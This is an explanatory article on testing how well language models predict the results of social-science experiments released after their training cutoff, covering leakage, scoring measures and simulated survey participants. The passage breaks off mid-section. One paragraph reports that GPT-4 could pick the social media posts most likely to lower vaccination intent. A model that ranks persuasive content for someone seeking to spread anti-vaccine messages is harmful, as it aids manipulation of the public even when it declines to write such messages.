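# Backtesting language models on research results published after their training cutoff

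## What it means to backtest a model on research results

In a backtest, a forecaster predicts outcomes that the testers already know, using only information from before those outcomes became public. Traders have long tested investment rules this way on old prices, and in recent years researchers have done the same with large language models. A model's training data stop at some date, called its training cutoff, and anything published later should be new to the model. For example, if economists publish an experiment in June, testers can give the plan of that experiment to a model whose training data stopped in January, ask it to predict the result, and check the answer immediately.

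Backtesting is attractive because it is fast, whereas many of the forecasts that people most want cannot be scored soon. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability that a new policy will lower employment. Employment will change for many other reasons, and nobody will observe the same country in the same years without the policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argued that forecasting tournaments have neglected policy partly because questions about a policy's effects rarely have answers that anyone can check, and the answers to long-run questions may be decades away. Asking for two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, does not solve the problem. In their example, a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because mandates are more likely when an epidemic is bad. Karger and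 colleagues proposed scoring forecasters on how closely they predict the median forecast of a separate panel. This gives a score without waiting, but it measures forecasts against other people's opinions.

An experiment can answer the causal question, at least for the people who took part in it, but experiments are slow. Researchers use a website called the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect forecasts of their own results. One survey there concerns a leave policy that the travel company Trip.com is piloting from May 2026 to April 2027, so nobody can score forecasts of the full year's effects until the pilot ends. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the 100 projects that researchers posted on the platform from 2020 to 2024, and had results for only 66 of them.

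New studies come out every week, and many answer questions that a forecaster could have been asked years earlier. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested language models on studies including a trial on HIV medication, which was entered in a public registry in September 2018 and had its results released between February and April 2026. Someone who forecast the results at registration would have waited more than seven years to be scored, while a model with a cutoff in late 2025 could be scored as soon as the paper appeared.

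### What the model has to predict

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets the intervention. Suppose they draw lots among 400 pupils, so that 200 get a tutor and the other 200, the control group, carry on as before. The two groups start out alike except for chance differences. At the end of the year, the tutored pupils average 73 points on a test and the control group averages 70. The treatment effect is the difference that the tutoring made, estimated here at 3 points.

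Another draw of lots would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from draw to draw. If the spread of individual scores (their standard deviation, or SD) is 15 points, the standard error here is 15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 points. By a common rule of thumb, the true effect plausibly lies within two standard errors of the estimate, here between 0 and 6 points. The published figure of 3 points is therefore also an estimate, and a forecaster who is right about the true effect of the tutoring can still predict a different number.

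Effects measured in test points, dollars and doctor's visits can't be compared directly, so researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. A gain of 3 points on a test with an SD of 15 is an effect of 0.2 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the SD is √(p(1 − p)). If half of the control group has a job, the SD is 0.5, so a rise of 5 percentage points in employment is an effect of 0.1 SD. Effects of the same size in SDs can still differ in importance. An effect of 0.1 SD on income may matter far more to a government than an effect of 0.1 SD on an attitude score.

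Many researchers also post a dated public description of their study, called a preregistration, before they know the results. It typically names the treatments, the sample and the planned outcomes. A pre-analysis plan also sets out the statistical analysis. Economists mostly use the American Economic Association's registry, and researchers in many fields use the Open Science Framework. The practice began as a way to prevent researchers from selecting flattering results afterwards. It also suits backtests, because a forecaster could have read the description before the results were known, while the finished paper's abstract would reveal them.

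### The steps of a backtest

To backtest a model, the tester finds its training cutoff, looks for studies whose results became public later, prepares questions about those results, has the model predict the answers, and compares the predictions with what the studies reported. One of the six models in Vivalt's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has a reported cutoff of April 30, 2026, so only results first released from May onwards counted for that model. Vivalt searched registries, working-paper series and the wider web for such results. Language models then wrote and reviewed the questions using the study plans, without access to the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The forecasting models received the plan and the questions, with web search switched off, and returned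 a number and a range for each question.

The final comparison is difficult. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but for most of them Vivalt could not find a single matching number in the paper, because the outcome was reported differently, for another group or period, or not at all. After conversion to SD units and checks on the matches, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, about a tenth of the total. These cover outcomes that researchers described clearly in advance and then reported in much the same form, so they may well be easier to predict than the rest.

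In a live forecast, the forecaster makes a prediction before anyone knows the result and is scored once the result is known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, treat this as the gold standard. They explain the popularity of backtests by the wait for results, which can last months or years, while developers want to compare new models immediately. A backtest can use the same question and scoring formula as a live forecast, but the answer already exists somewhere, often on the open web. The tester therefore has to show from dates and documents that the answer never reached the model or leaked into the question. Whether a backtest can ever stand in for a live forecast depends largely on how well testers can show this.

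### Four dates

Suppose a developer reports a training cutoff of January 31, 2026 for a new model and releases it on May 20. That winter, a team of economists finishes an experiment on tutoring. On March 10, a university posts the team's seminar abstract, which includes the main finding. A journal publishes the paper in February 2027.

The journal published the result a year after the model's training data ends, but anyone could already read the finding eleven months earlier, so the journal's date is nearly useless for a backtest. The relevant date is that of the first public trace, March 10, which is less than six weeks after the reported cutoff and ten weeks before the release. The finding therefore qualifies as a post-cutoff result if the reported cutoff is right. It would not qualify if the seminar had taken place on January 10, regardless of the journal's date.

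Traces of this sort are common. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared early in seminar and conference abstracts, presentation slides, a programme report, and possibly one author's remarks to the media. Large collections need a simpler rule, because nobody can go through every author's slides. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, assembled 4,760 scientific advances and checked publication dates across several academic platforms to establish when each advance first became publicly observable.

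The reported cutoff is the developer's own statement, and developers make it for the benefit of users, who want to know from what point the model's answers may be out of date. Some give more than one. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 and a training data cutoff of August 2025, and a backtest needs the later of the two. Others give none: *IdeaTaste* drew on four models from 2026, and only Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came with a stated data cutoff, so *IdeaTaste* (2026) could compare papers from before and after the cutoff for that model alone. Even a stated date can be off by a few months, according to Paleka and colleagues, who therefore point to the release date as the strict limit. A model whose internal parameters no longer change after release cannot have learned from text that did not yet exist. (The provider can still add later facts to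 the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.)

Using the release date leaves fewer results to test on. In the invented example, it would rule out the tutoring study and everything else from February to May. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that the usable window was already shrinking, as cutoffs moved closer to release dates and new models replaced old ones faster. Vivalt's sample is also smaller when the window starts later, with 36 papers for models that can be tested on results from January 2026 and 21 for the one model that has to start in May.

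*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a backtest score as a mixture of skill, recency and leakage. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on matters close to its cutoff, where its knowledge is freshest. Leakage is information about the outcome that a real forecaster could not have had. A good score on a study from just after the cutoff may partly reflect all three.

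### From the model's answer to a score

Testers get predictions from a model in three main ways. With simulated participants, the model answers a survey many times as different people, only some of whom see the treatment, and the testers compute the effect from the answers. With direct effect-size forecasts, the model reads a description of the study and states the size of the effect, as in Vivalt's test. With choice questions, the model picks the true finding from a list. For example, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) listed the finding that housing vouchers reduce employment, the reverse finding, and a statement that vouchers and employment are unrelated.

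The measure of accuracy depends on the kind of answer the model gives. In the formulas below, f is a forecast effect, y is the reported effect, n is the number of forecasts, and a bar marks an average. For the Brier score, p is a stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Measure | Formula | Worked number |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Σ(f − f̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] | Forecasts 0.2, 0.1, 0.3; results 0.1, 0.2, 0.3: 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 |
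| Share of correct signs | forecasts with the same sign as the result / n | 4 of 5 forecasts: 80% |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Σ(f − y)² / n | Same forecasts as in the first row: (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) / 3 = 0.0067 |
| Brier score | (p − o)², averaged over questions | p = 0.7: 0.09 if the event happens, 0.49 if not |
| Interval coverage | results inside the forecast interval / n | 8 of 10 results: 80% |

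A correlation of 1 means that forecasts and results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For MSE and the Brier score, lower is better. Coverage should match the stated level. If only 60% of results fall inside a model's 80% intervals, the model is overconfident.

Each of these numbers can make a forecaster look better than it is. Most interventions help a little, so a forecaster that always answers "positive" will get most signs right. Very wide intervals achieve high coverage but are useless for making decisions. A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecaster that always states the correct base rate b, with no insight into any single case, has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. So a score needs a benchmark on the same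 questions, such as always predicting zero or always predicting the average effect.

Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size, which matters a good deal for treatment effects. Suppose three interventions have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 SD, and a model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is 1 and every sign is correct, but every prediction is double the true effect. The MSE is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.047, the same as predicting zero for all three. The forecasts in the table's first row, which put the two weaker interventions in the wrong order, have a correlation of only 0.5 but an MSE one seventh as large.

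Which forecaster is better depends on the use. An agency can rely on the model with the doubled predictions to pick the most effective of the three programmes, but would overspend if it used that model to decide whether any of them is worth its cost. Human forecasters make the same error to a lesser degree. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people on the Social Science Prediction Platform overestimate treatment effects on average, although the average forecast for an effect is quite predictive of the result. The platform's team therefore advises researchers to shrink forecasts towards realistic benchmarks before using them to plan a study.

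## Simulated participants in survey experiments and megastudies

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict the results of experiments by simulating the participants. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. A survey experiment randomly assigns people something to read or watch before they answer the main questions in a questionnaire. All 70 experiments used nationally representative samples, which resemble the wider population in characteristics such as age and education.

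Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had described the project in a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. That version also covered 70 experiments, but with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

### From a profile to a treatment effect

Suppose an experiment tests whether an article about nurses' working conditions increases support for paying nurses more, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. To predict the result, researchers write a demographic profile of, say, a 52-year-old woman from Ohio who finished high school and usually votes Republican. They give GPT-4 the profile, the article and the survey question, and GPT-4 answers as that person might. For the control condition, they leave out the article. They repeat this for many profiles, average the answers in each condition and subtract the control average from the treatment average.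 If the simulated participants average 66 with the article and 58 without it, the predicted treatment effect is 8 points.

GPT-4 is never asked for an effect size, unlike the models that Vivalt tested. The predicted effect is the difference between its estimates for the two conditions, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. Its estimates of people's views can therefore be wrong while the predicted effect is still fairly accurate. If real participants average 49 with the article and 45 without it, GPT-4's estimate of support in the control group is 13 points too high, but its error on the treatment effect is only 4 points.

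### How closely the predictions matched

In the working paper, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed the data that the team released with the *Nature* paper and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. By either figure, GPT-4 was good at telling strong treatments from weak ones across the archive.

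The team also got high correlations from open-weight models, which makes the finding easier to check because anyone can download their parameters. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, Bickley pointed out that a provider can change or retire a proprietary model such as GPT-4 without notice.

People forecast the same results, and the working paper describes GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing them. In *Nature*, the team described GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. Pooling averages many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than relying on one person because individual errors partly cancel. Bickley reported that combining human and GPT-4 forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

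One would expect such a gain if people and models make partly different mistakes. Suppose both forecasts are right on average and have the same MSE, and their errors have correlation ρ. The average of the two forecasts then has (1 + ρ)/2 times the MSE of either one. Averaging removes a quarter of the MSE when ρ = 0.5, and nothing when ρ = 1, where the two always make the same mistake.

An earlier test on a single study gave similar results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Averaged forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts, but only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's immediate predecessor. One study is a narrow basis for ranking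 GPT-4 against people, however, because a forecaster who understands the study's main pattern will get many of its effects right at once.

### Which results were new to GPT-4

GPT-4 could have read about many of the 70 experiments during training, so Hewitt and colleagues split the archive by date in the working paper. The correlation was 0.74 for the 37 studies that were public before GPT-4's training cutoff and 0.90 for the 33 that were not. If GPT-4 had mostly been repeating results from memory, one would expect it to do worse on the second group. Hewitt made this argument to Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, and said that many people would have expected the model to fail on new experiments.

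The figure may be higher for the newer studies because they were easier to predict. The two groups contain different experiments, so comparing them can't measure leakage. Still, GPT-4 reached a high correlation on studies that the team classed as unpublished.

How much this proves depends on what "unpublished" means. Many of the experiments came from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals it accepts. TESS puts study descriptions, materials and data on its website, generally after a period in which only the original researchers can use the data, and some of its study pages summarise the findings. A researcher could run an experiment in 2018, have the data appear on the site in 2019 and publish no paper until 2023. If the first public trace counts as publication, that result would have been available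 well before GPT-4's cutoff. In *Nature*, the team used a stricter description, saying that nobody had "published or publicly posted" the studies by the cutoff, and still found high correlations.

The cutoff is also slightly uncertain. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI stated that the vast majority of the pre-training data ends in September 2021, but that the training data include a small amount of more recent material. Nobody outside the company can check whether that material mentions any of the 33 studies, so the group may not consist only of post-cutoff results. A small amount of later text is unlikely to cover most of a set of little-known survey experiments, though, so this probably explains little of the 0.90.

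Hewitt and colleagues also looked for signs that GPT-4 recognised the studies. For studies whose author GPT-4 could not name, the correlation was 0.69, lower than the overall 0.85 but still substantial. This check is weak because a model may have seen a finding in training without being able to name its author. Conversely, when Shao and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an experiment about climate attitudes, the model recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published figure used to test recall.

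A new result may also be easy to guess. Suppose an experiment from 2022 finds that people support a charity more after reading a moving story about someone it helped. A model that has read older research on charitable giving could predict this without having seen the study. This is legitimate skill, but it may not carry over to findings that go against earlier research. Lehr and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success in predicting highly novel data. They tested older versions of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

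Newer models are harder to test this way because their training data include more of the archive and some can search the web while answering. Hewitt told Miller that researchers may need to build an archive of unpublished studies that have never been on the internet.

### Predicted effects that are too large

GPT-4 predicted effects that were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. In the working paper, the typical error was 10.9 points. This is the root mean squared error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the MSE and so has the same units as the effects. When Hewitt and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.56, the error fell to 5.3 points. Three invented studies illustrate how this works, with all effects in points:

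| Study | GPT-4's prediction | Prediction × 0.56 | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 5.6 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 11.2 | 12 |
| RMSE | 6.2 | 1.7 | |

The original predictions are only slightly better than always predicting zero, which would give an RMSE of 7.5 here. Rescaling reduces the error by more than two-thirds and leaves the correlation unchanged. It cannot correct a wrong sign, and study B still has a larger predicted effect than study A even though B's reported effect is smaller.

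The best factor for a set of studies is Σ(f × y) / Σf², where f is a prediction and y is the reported effect. In the example, this is (20 + 30 + 240) / (25 + 100 + 400) = 0.55. Hewitt and colleagues likewise estimated their factor of 0.56 from reported effects, which a forecaster would not have for a new study. The error of 5.3 points therefore measures how closely GPT-4's predictions can be scaled to fit known results, and a forecaster could do worse on new studies.

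One remedy is to leave out each study in turn, estimate the factor from the others and apply it to the study left out. Shao and colleagues did this with the 156 comparisons. They measured skill as the proportional reduction in MSE compared with always predicting zero. Rescaling raised the skill of GPT-4's predictions from 0.10 to 0.66. The correction thus works on studies that were not used to estimate it, at least when they come from the same archive and the same model makes the predictions.

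Multiplying simulated effects by 0.56 may fail for another model. In a preregistered test, Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate participants in two experiments on climate attitudes. In one, which had 4,003 American participants, the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. The researchers built each simulated participant from a real respondent's earlier answers and put it through both conditions in separate sessions, which is impossible with a real person. The information shifted real respondents' beliefs about other people's views by 0.351 SD, but shifted Sonnet's simulated answers by only 0.065 SD. Multiplying by 0.56 would reduce the simulated effect to 0.036 SD and make the prediction worse.

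Shao and colleagues singled out this outcome after looking at the results, so it could be an unusually bad case. They found no sign that Sonnet exaggerated the effects on the outcomes they had planned to test. The right correction apparently depends on the model and the outcome, so a researcher with a new model would need some experiments with known results to estimate it.

### How often a prediction of zero is good enough

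Some researchers check a simulation by testing whether each simulated effect is close enough to the human one. A common rule is that the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects must lie within a chosen margin of zero. Shao and colleagues used a margin of 0.20 SD, and 58 of the 156 comparisons for GPT-4 met the rule.

GPT-4 met the margin 58 times, but always predicting zero would have met it 72 times. For a prediction of zero, the difference is the human effect b, so the prediction passes whenever |b| + 1.645 × SE is below 0.20, where SE is the standard error of the human estimate. For example, an experiment with an effect of 0.05 SD and a standard error of 0.05 gives 0.05 + 0.082 = 0.132, so a prediction of zero would pass. Of GPT-4's 58 passes, 42 were on comparisons where zero also passed.

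The remaining 16 are better evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments. Shao and colleagues calculated how often a simulation with as much random noise as GPT-4's, but no response to the treatment, would pass where a forecast of no effect fails. They expected 1.58 such passes, about a tenth of GPT-4's 16. GPT-4 therefore picked up real effects, but it also predicted sizeable effects where the true ones were small. In many cases this made it less accurate than a forecast of no effect.

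Checking whether a simulation matches the original study on statistical significance has the same weakness. Of the 156 human results, 93 were not significant, so a forecaster who always predicted "no significant effect" would be right 60% of the time. GPT-4 matched the human result on 91 (58%) or 110 (71%) of the comparisons, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of its predictions.

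### Differences between groups

GPT-4 was much weaker at predicting how effects differ between groups than at predicting average effects. These differences matter to a campaign that wants to know, for example, whether an argument that persuades Democrats puts off Republicans. Bickley reported that GPT-4 performed broadly well within demographic groups, with somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples. But a model can do well within each group and still fail to predict the difference between them. If an article moves women by 5 points and men by 3, a prediction of 4 points for both is only one point off for each group but misses the 2-point difference between them.

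Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *A Large-Scale Replication of Psychological Experiments with LLMs*, found a similar gap when they had GPT-4 take part in 154 experiments from leading social science journals. It reproduced 76% of 618 main effects but only 47% of 138 interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites ranges of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions from this line of work. Cui and colleagues' results are not a backtest, because GPT-4 may have read the published experiments. They do suggest that interactions were hard to reproduce even though GPT-4 may have seen the findings.

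Part of the difficulty comes from noise in the human data. In the earlier example of 400 pupils and test scores with an SD of 15, the average effect of tutoring had a standard error of 1.5 points. If half the pupils in each condition are girls, the effects for girls and for boys each have a standard error of 15 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 2.1 points. The difference between them has a standard error of √(2.1² + 2.1²) = 3 points, twice that of the average effect. Differences between groups are also often smaller than the effects themselves. Even a perfect forecast of the true differences could then correlate weakly with the reported differences, which are largely noise. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also work out how high it could have been.

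### Why correlations fall within megastudies

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many interventions against the same outcome. For example, it might compare how much 20 different messages increase vaccination in the same population. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, up from nine megastudies and 346 effects in the working paper. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the measured effects less strongly than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. The correlations were also lower in field settings, where researchers measure what people do in everyday life.

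The main archive mixes experiments on many topics, so a forecaster can get a high correlation there by knowing which kinds of experiment produce large effects. Suppose one experiment has three treatments with effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and another has three with effects of 11, 12 and 13. A forecaster predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. The forecaster has ranked the treatments in reverse order within each experiment, so the correlation within each is −1, but the correlation across all six effects is 0.95. An organisation that has already chosen its topic and needs the best of three messages would pick the worst one if it followed these forecasts.

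Correlations can also fall when the forecaster is just as accurate as before. Let τ be the SD of the true effects, e the SD of the forecaster's errors and s the SD of the sampling noise in the reported effects. If the errors and noise are unrelated to the true effects and to each other, the expected correlation is roughly

τ² / √[(τ² + e²)(τ² + s²)].

With e = 4 points and s = 2 points, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.32 when the SD of the true effects falls from 8 points to 2. Interventions in a megastudy share an outcome and a population and often use similar methods, so their effects tend to lie close together. Experts face the same difficulty, which fits the finding that their correlations were also modest.

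The pooled correlation of 0.85 is therefore relevant to someone who wants to know whether a topic or type of treatment is promising at all. Many users instead want to choose among similar interventions. The megastudy results are a better guide for that, and there GPT-4 looks about as useful as a panel of experts, who have limited success at this difficult judgement.

A simulated questionnaire leaves out some of what affects the results of a field experiment. A simulated participant always reads the whole text, whereas real people delete messages, skim them or forget them before acting. If a reminder increases clinic visits by 5 percentage points among people who read it, but only 40% read it, the effect on everyone sent it is 2 points. People may also say they intend to get vaccinated and then not go. GPT-4 could in principle account for all this if a researcher asked it to predict the effect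 directly, but it has little opportunity to do so when it simulates one attentive person at a time.

The ability to rank messages can also help people who want to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley concluded from this that safeguards need to cover more than writing harmful messages, since a model that refuses to write them may still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

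### Training models on past experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models further on the answers of individual participants, whereas GPT-4 learned about human behaviour as a by-product of learning to predict text. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies held out of this further training, their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely than the model they started from.

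The model's improvement on studies held out of finetuning shows that it learned something that carries over from one experiment to another. But holding studies out doesn't make their findings post-cutoff results. All 210 experiments are openly available, and the original model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. Both versions would have had that exposure, so it alone does not explain the improvement, though it could inflate the accuracy of both. The measure also differs from the one in the *Nature* paper. A model can match the spread of people's answers within each condition more closely without predicting the difference between conditions any better.

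### What a prediction is worth in data

Correlations and errors don't directly tell a researcher whether a prediction can save the cost of collecting data. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, proposed a measure called the equivalent sample size. It is the smallest number of real observations from which a conventional statistical model could learn to predict at least as well as the language model. In symbols,

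N* = min{N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM)},

where e(LLM) is the language model's average error and e(N) is the expected error of the conventional model after training on N observations.

To estimate the equivalent sample size, Gao and colleagues first describe each person in a survey to the language model, ask for a prediction and calculate the average error. They then divide the survey into blocks of N people, train the conventional model on one block, test it on everyone else and repeat this with each block. If the language model has an error of 0.20, and the conventional model's error is 0.24 after training on 100 people and 0.20 after training on 400, the equivalent sample size is at most 400. They run a series of statistical tests, starting with the smallest N, to get a lower bound on the true value.

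Gao and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US households, using open models with documented training cutoffs. The language models predicted hourly wages about as well as a conventional model trained on about 20 observations, and home ownership about as well as one trained on about 600. A researcher who can interview 50 people would therefore do better to use the interviews to predict wages and a language model to predict home ownership. These numbers also depend on the choice of conventional model. A badly chosen one needs more data to match the language model, which makes the language model look more useful, so they recommend comparing against a strong one.

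These examples concern characteristics of individuals, but Gao and colleagues also extend the measure to treatment effects. It can be roughly calculated for GPT-4 by assuming that an outcome on a 100-point scale has an SD of 25. An experiment with N people, half of them treated, would then estimate the effect with a standard error of 50/√N. Setting this equal to GPT-4's error of 10.9 points in the working paper gives N = 21, and its error of 5.3 points after rescaling gives N = 89. By this estimate, GPT-4's rescaled prediction is about as accurate as an experiment with 90 participants. The true value would be somewhat higher, because part of the measured error is sampling noise in the human results. This level of accuracy is enough to help design a study, but far too low to replace one with 2,000 participants.

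### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Critics object to treating a language model's answers as a sample of people. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research*, argues that a model in the role of a Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training data, rather than drawing a farmer at random from the population. The usual statistics for samples therefore don't apply. A larger random sample of real people brings an estimate closer to the truth, but even a million answers from a model only give a very precise estimate of what the model would say, including its errors.

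The simulated answers also vary too little. Madden cites experiments in which simulated answers clustered much more tightly than those of real people. This narrow spread alone can exaggerate effects if a researcher divides by the SD of the simulated answers. A difference of 3 points is 0.2 SD when the SD is 15, but 0.4 SD when it is 7.5. Answers may also depend on the order in which a model generates the participants, if its earlier answers remain in its context. Madden recommends generating each participant independently and comparing the results with human data under a preregistered plan.

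Evidence about individuals supports some of this caution. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a study in which digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views. Such simulations could still predict average effects well, because errors about individuals can cancel out. But the errors matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a particular person or a small minority thinks.

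Another objection is that successful predictions may give researchers a false sense of understanding. Bickley cites Messeri and Crockett's warning that AI systems can create "illusions of understanding". GPT-4 may correctly predict that one message will work better than another without reliably explaining why, and a team that stops running experiments may never find out. This is a reason not to treat the prediction as a theory, but much less of a reason to ignore it when choosing which messages to test.

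The *Nature* paper makes a more limited claim than the one some critics attack. It presents language models as a way to augment experiments, for example by piloting a study, selecting interventions or identifying findings that need replication. Hewitt told Miller that replacing human experiments with simulations could be harmful, and that in most cases researchers do not yet know whether a model is reliable enough for their purpose. But Hewitt would "definitely" simulate a new experiment on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines before running it. If the simulation is wrong, the researchers will have chosen a worse message to test, but the experiment with real people will still show how well it works.

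Statisticians can also use the predictions in the final estimate. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments*, call replacing participants with simulated responses "unreliable" and study methods that combine predictions with human data. In the simplest version, a model predicts the answers of 200 people who also take the survey. If the predictions average 60 and the real answers average 54, the predictions are 6 points too high on average. The model then predicts an average of 58 for 5,000 similar people who don't take the survey, and the researchers subtract 6 to get an estimate of 52. In an experiment, they can do this separately for each condition.

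How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. Suppose the real answers have an SD of 25 points, the predictions have an SD of 15, and the difference between answer and prediction has an SD of 20. Without the model, the average of 200 answers has a standard error of 25/√200 = 1.77 points. With the model, the standard error is √(20²/200 + 15²/5,000) = 1.43 points, about the same as surveying 306 people without it. If the predictions are unrelated to individual answers, they add noise, and researchers should give them no weight. Van Loon and Kanopka work out when such methods improve precision and provide software to help researchers decide how much of their budget to spend on human data.

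## Forecasts of effect sizes from preregistered study plans

Vivalt asked models to predict effects directly from the plans of economics studies, which ranged from incentives to take HIV medication to discounts in an online shop. Simulating participants is of little use for predicting whether two years of tutoring will raise test scores, because a simulated pupil's answers don't show the result. The first version of Vivalt's results came out in October 2026, and a revised version in November had more than twice as many questions.

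### From 100 records to 1,459 questions

Vivalt began with 100 candidate records, each linking a registered study to results that had apparently first become public in 2026. After checks on the dates and on how specific the plans were, 39 papers remained. Nearly all report randomised experiments. Two exceptions, one on school phone bans and one on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with US food benefits, compare how outcomes changed in places with and without the policy.

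Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into questions, and GPT-6 Astra checked them for duplicates, gaps and unclear units. Each question had to name an intervention, an outcome, a population and a numerical scale. It could concern a subgroup or a later follow-up as well as the main result, so a single plan could produce hundreds of questions. Most of them dropped out on the way to the final sample:

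| Stage | Questions | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the plans | 14,103 | |
| Matched to a result in the paper | 5,307 | 38% |
| Result convertible to SD units | 3,068 | 58% |
| Passed the final screening | 1,459 | 48% |

To match questions with results, language models extracted the numbers from each paper, along with the treatment group, outcome, sample and period each number described. They then paired each question with the closest result and scored the match from 0 to 100. The October version kept a pair only if it scored at least 60 and the question and result did not differ in any major respect, such as treatment group. Three of the 39 papers had no questions left after screening, which left 36.

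A poor match between the planned outcome and the published one makes a good forecaster look worse. If a plan specifies test scores after six months and the paper reports them after twelve, a correct forecast for six months may miss the published number. The same mismatches add noise to the benchmarks' scores, so the noise probably hides some of the difference between a skilled forecaster and a naive one.

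### One question in detail

The question about how pricing treatments affect a shop visitor's probability of buying comes from an experiment with a discount banner. Rodemeier (2020), in *Study on Nonlinear Pricing*, planned to randomly divide visitors to an online shop into 13 groups. Twelve groups would see an offer of 10% or 15% off, and the control group would see no offer. For some groups, the discount would apply only to purchases above 99 or 199 euros, and the banner would either display this threshold or show it only after a click. Some shoppers would also have to copy a code to get the discount.

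The plan gives a forecaster a good starting point because Rodemeier expected about 500,000 visitors and 9,000 purchases, a purchase rate of roughly 1.8%. A yes-or-no outcome with this probability has an SD of √(0.018 × 0.982) = 0.133, or 13.3 percentage points. If the offers raised the purchase rate from 1.8% to 2.4%, the shop would make a third more sales, but the effect would be only 0.6/13.3 = 0.045 SD. A forecaster who predicted no effect would then have a squared error of 0.002, less than a tenth of the best model's average across the whole test.

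Errors on rare outcomes are therefore almost always small, even when the forecaster misses something commercially important. Always predicting zero would also give small errors, so it is important to compare forecasts against that benchmark.

A scored question may also have little to do with what makes a paper interesting. In *Nonlinear Pricing and Revealed Salience*, Gennaioli, Rodemeier and Sun (2026) reported that many shoppers spent almost exactly the threshold amount, but that thresholds did not increase the share of shoppers who spent more than that. They attribute this to some people fixating on the threshold and others on the percentage. A model could predict the purchase probability perfectly without anticipating this spending pattern or the explanation for it.

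### Three windows for six models

For each question, the models gave an average forecast and several percentiles, including the 10th and 90th, which bound an 80% interval. Vivalt switched off web search, document retrieval and code, and used each model's highest reasoning setting.

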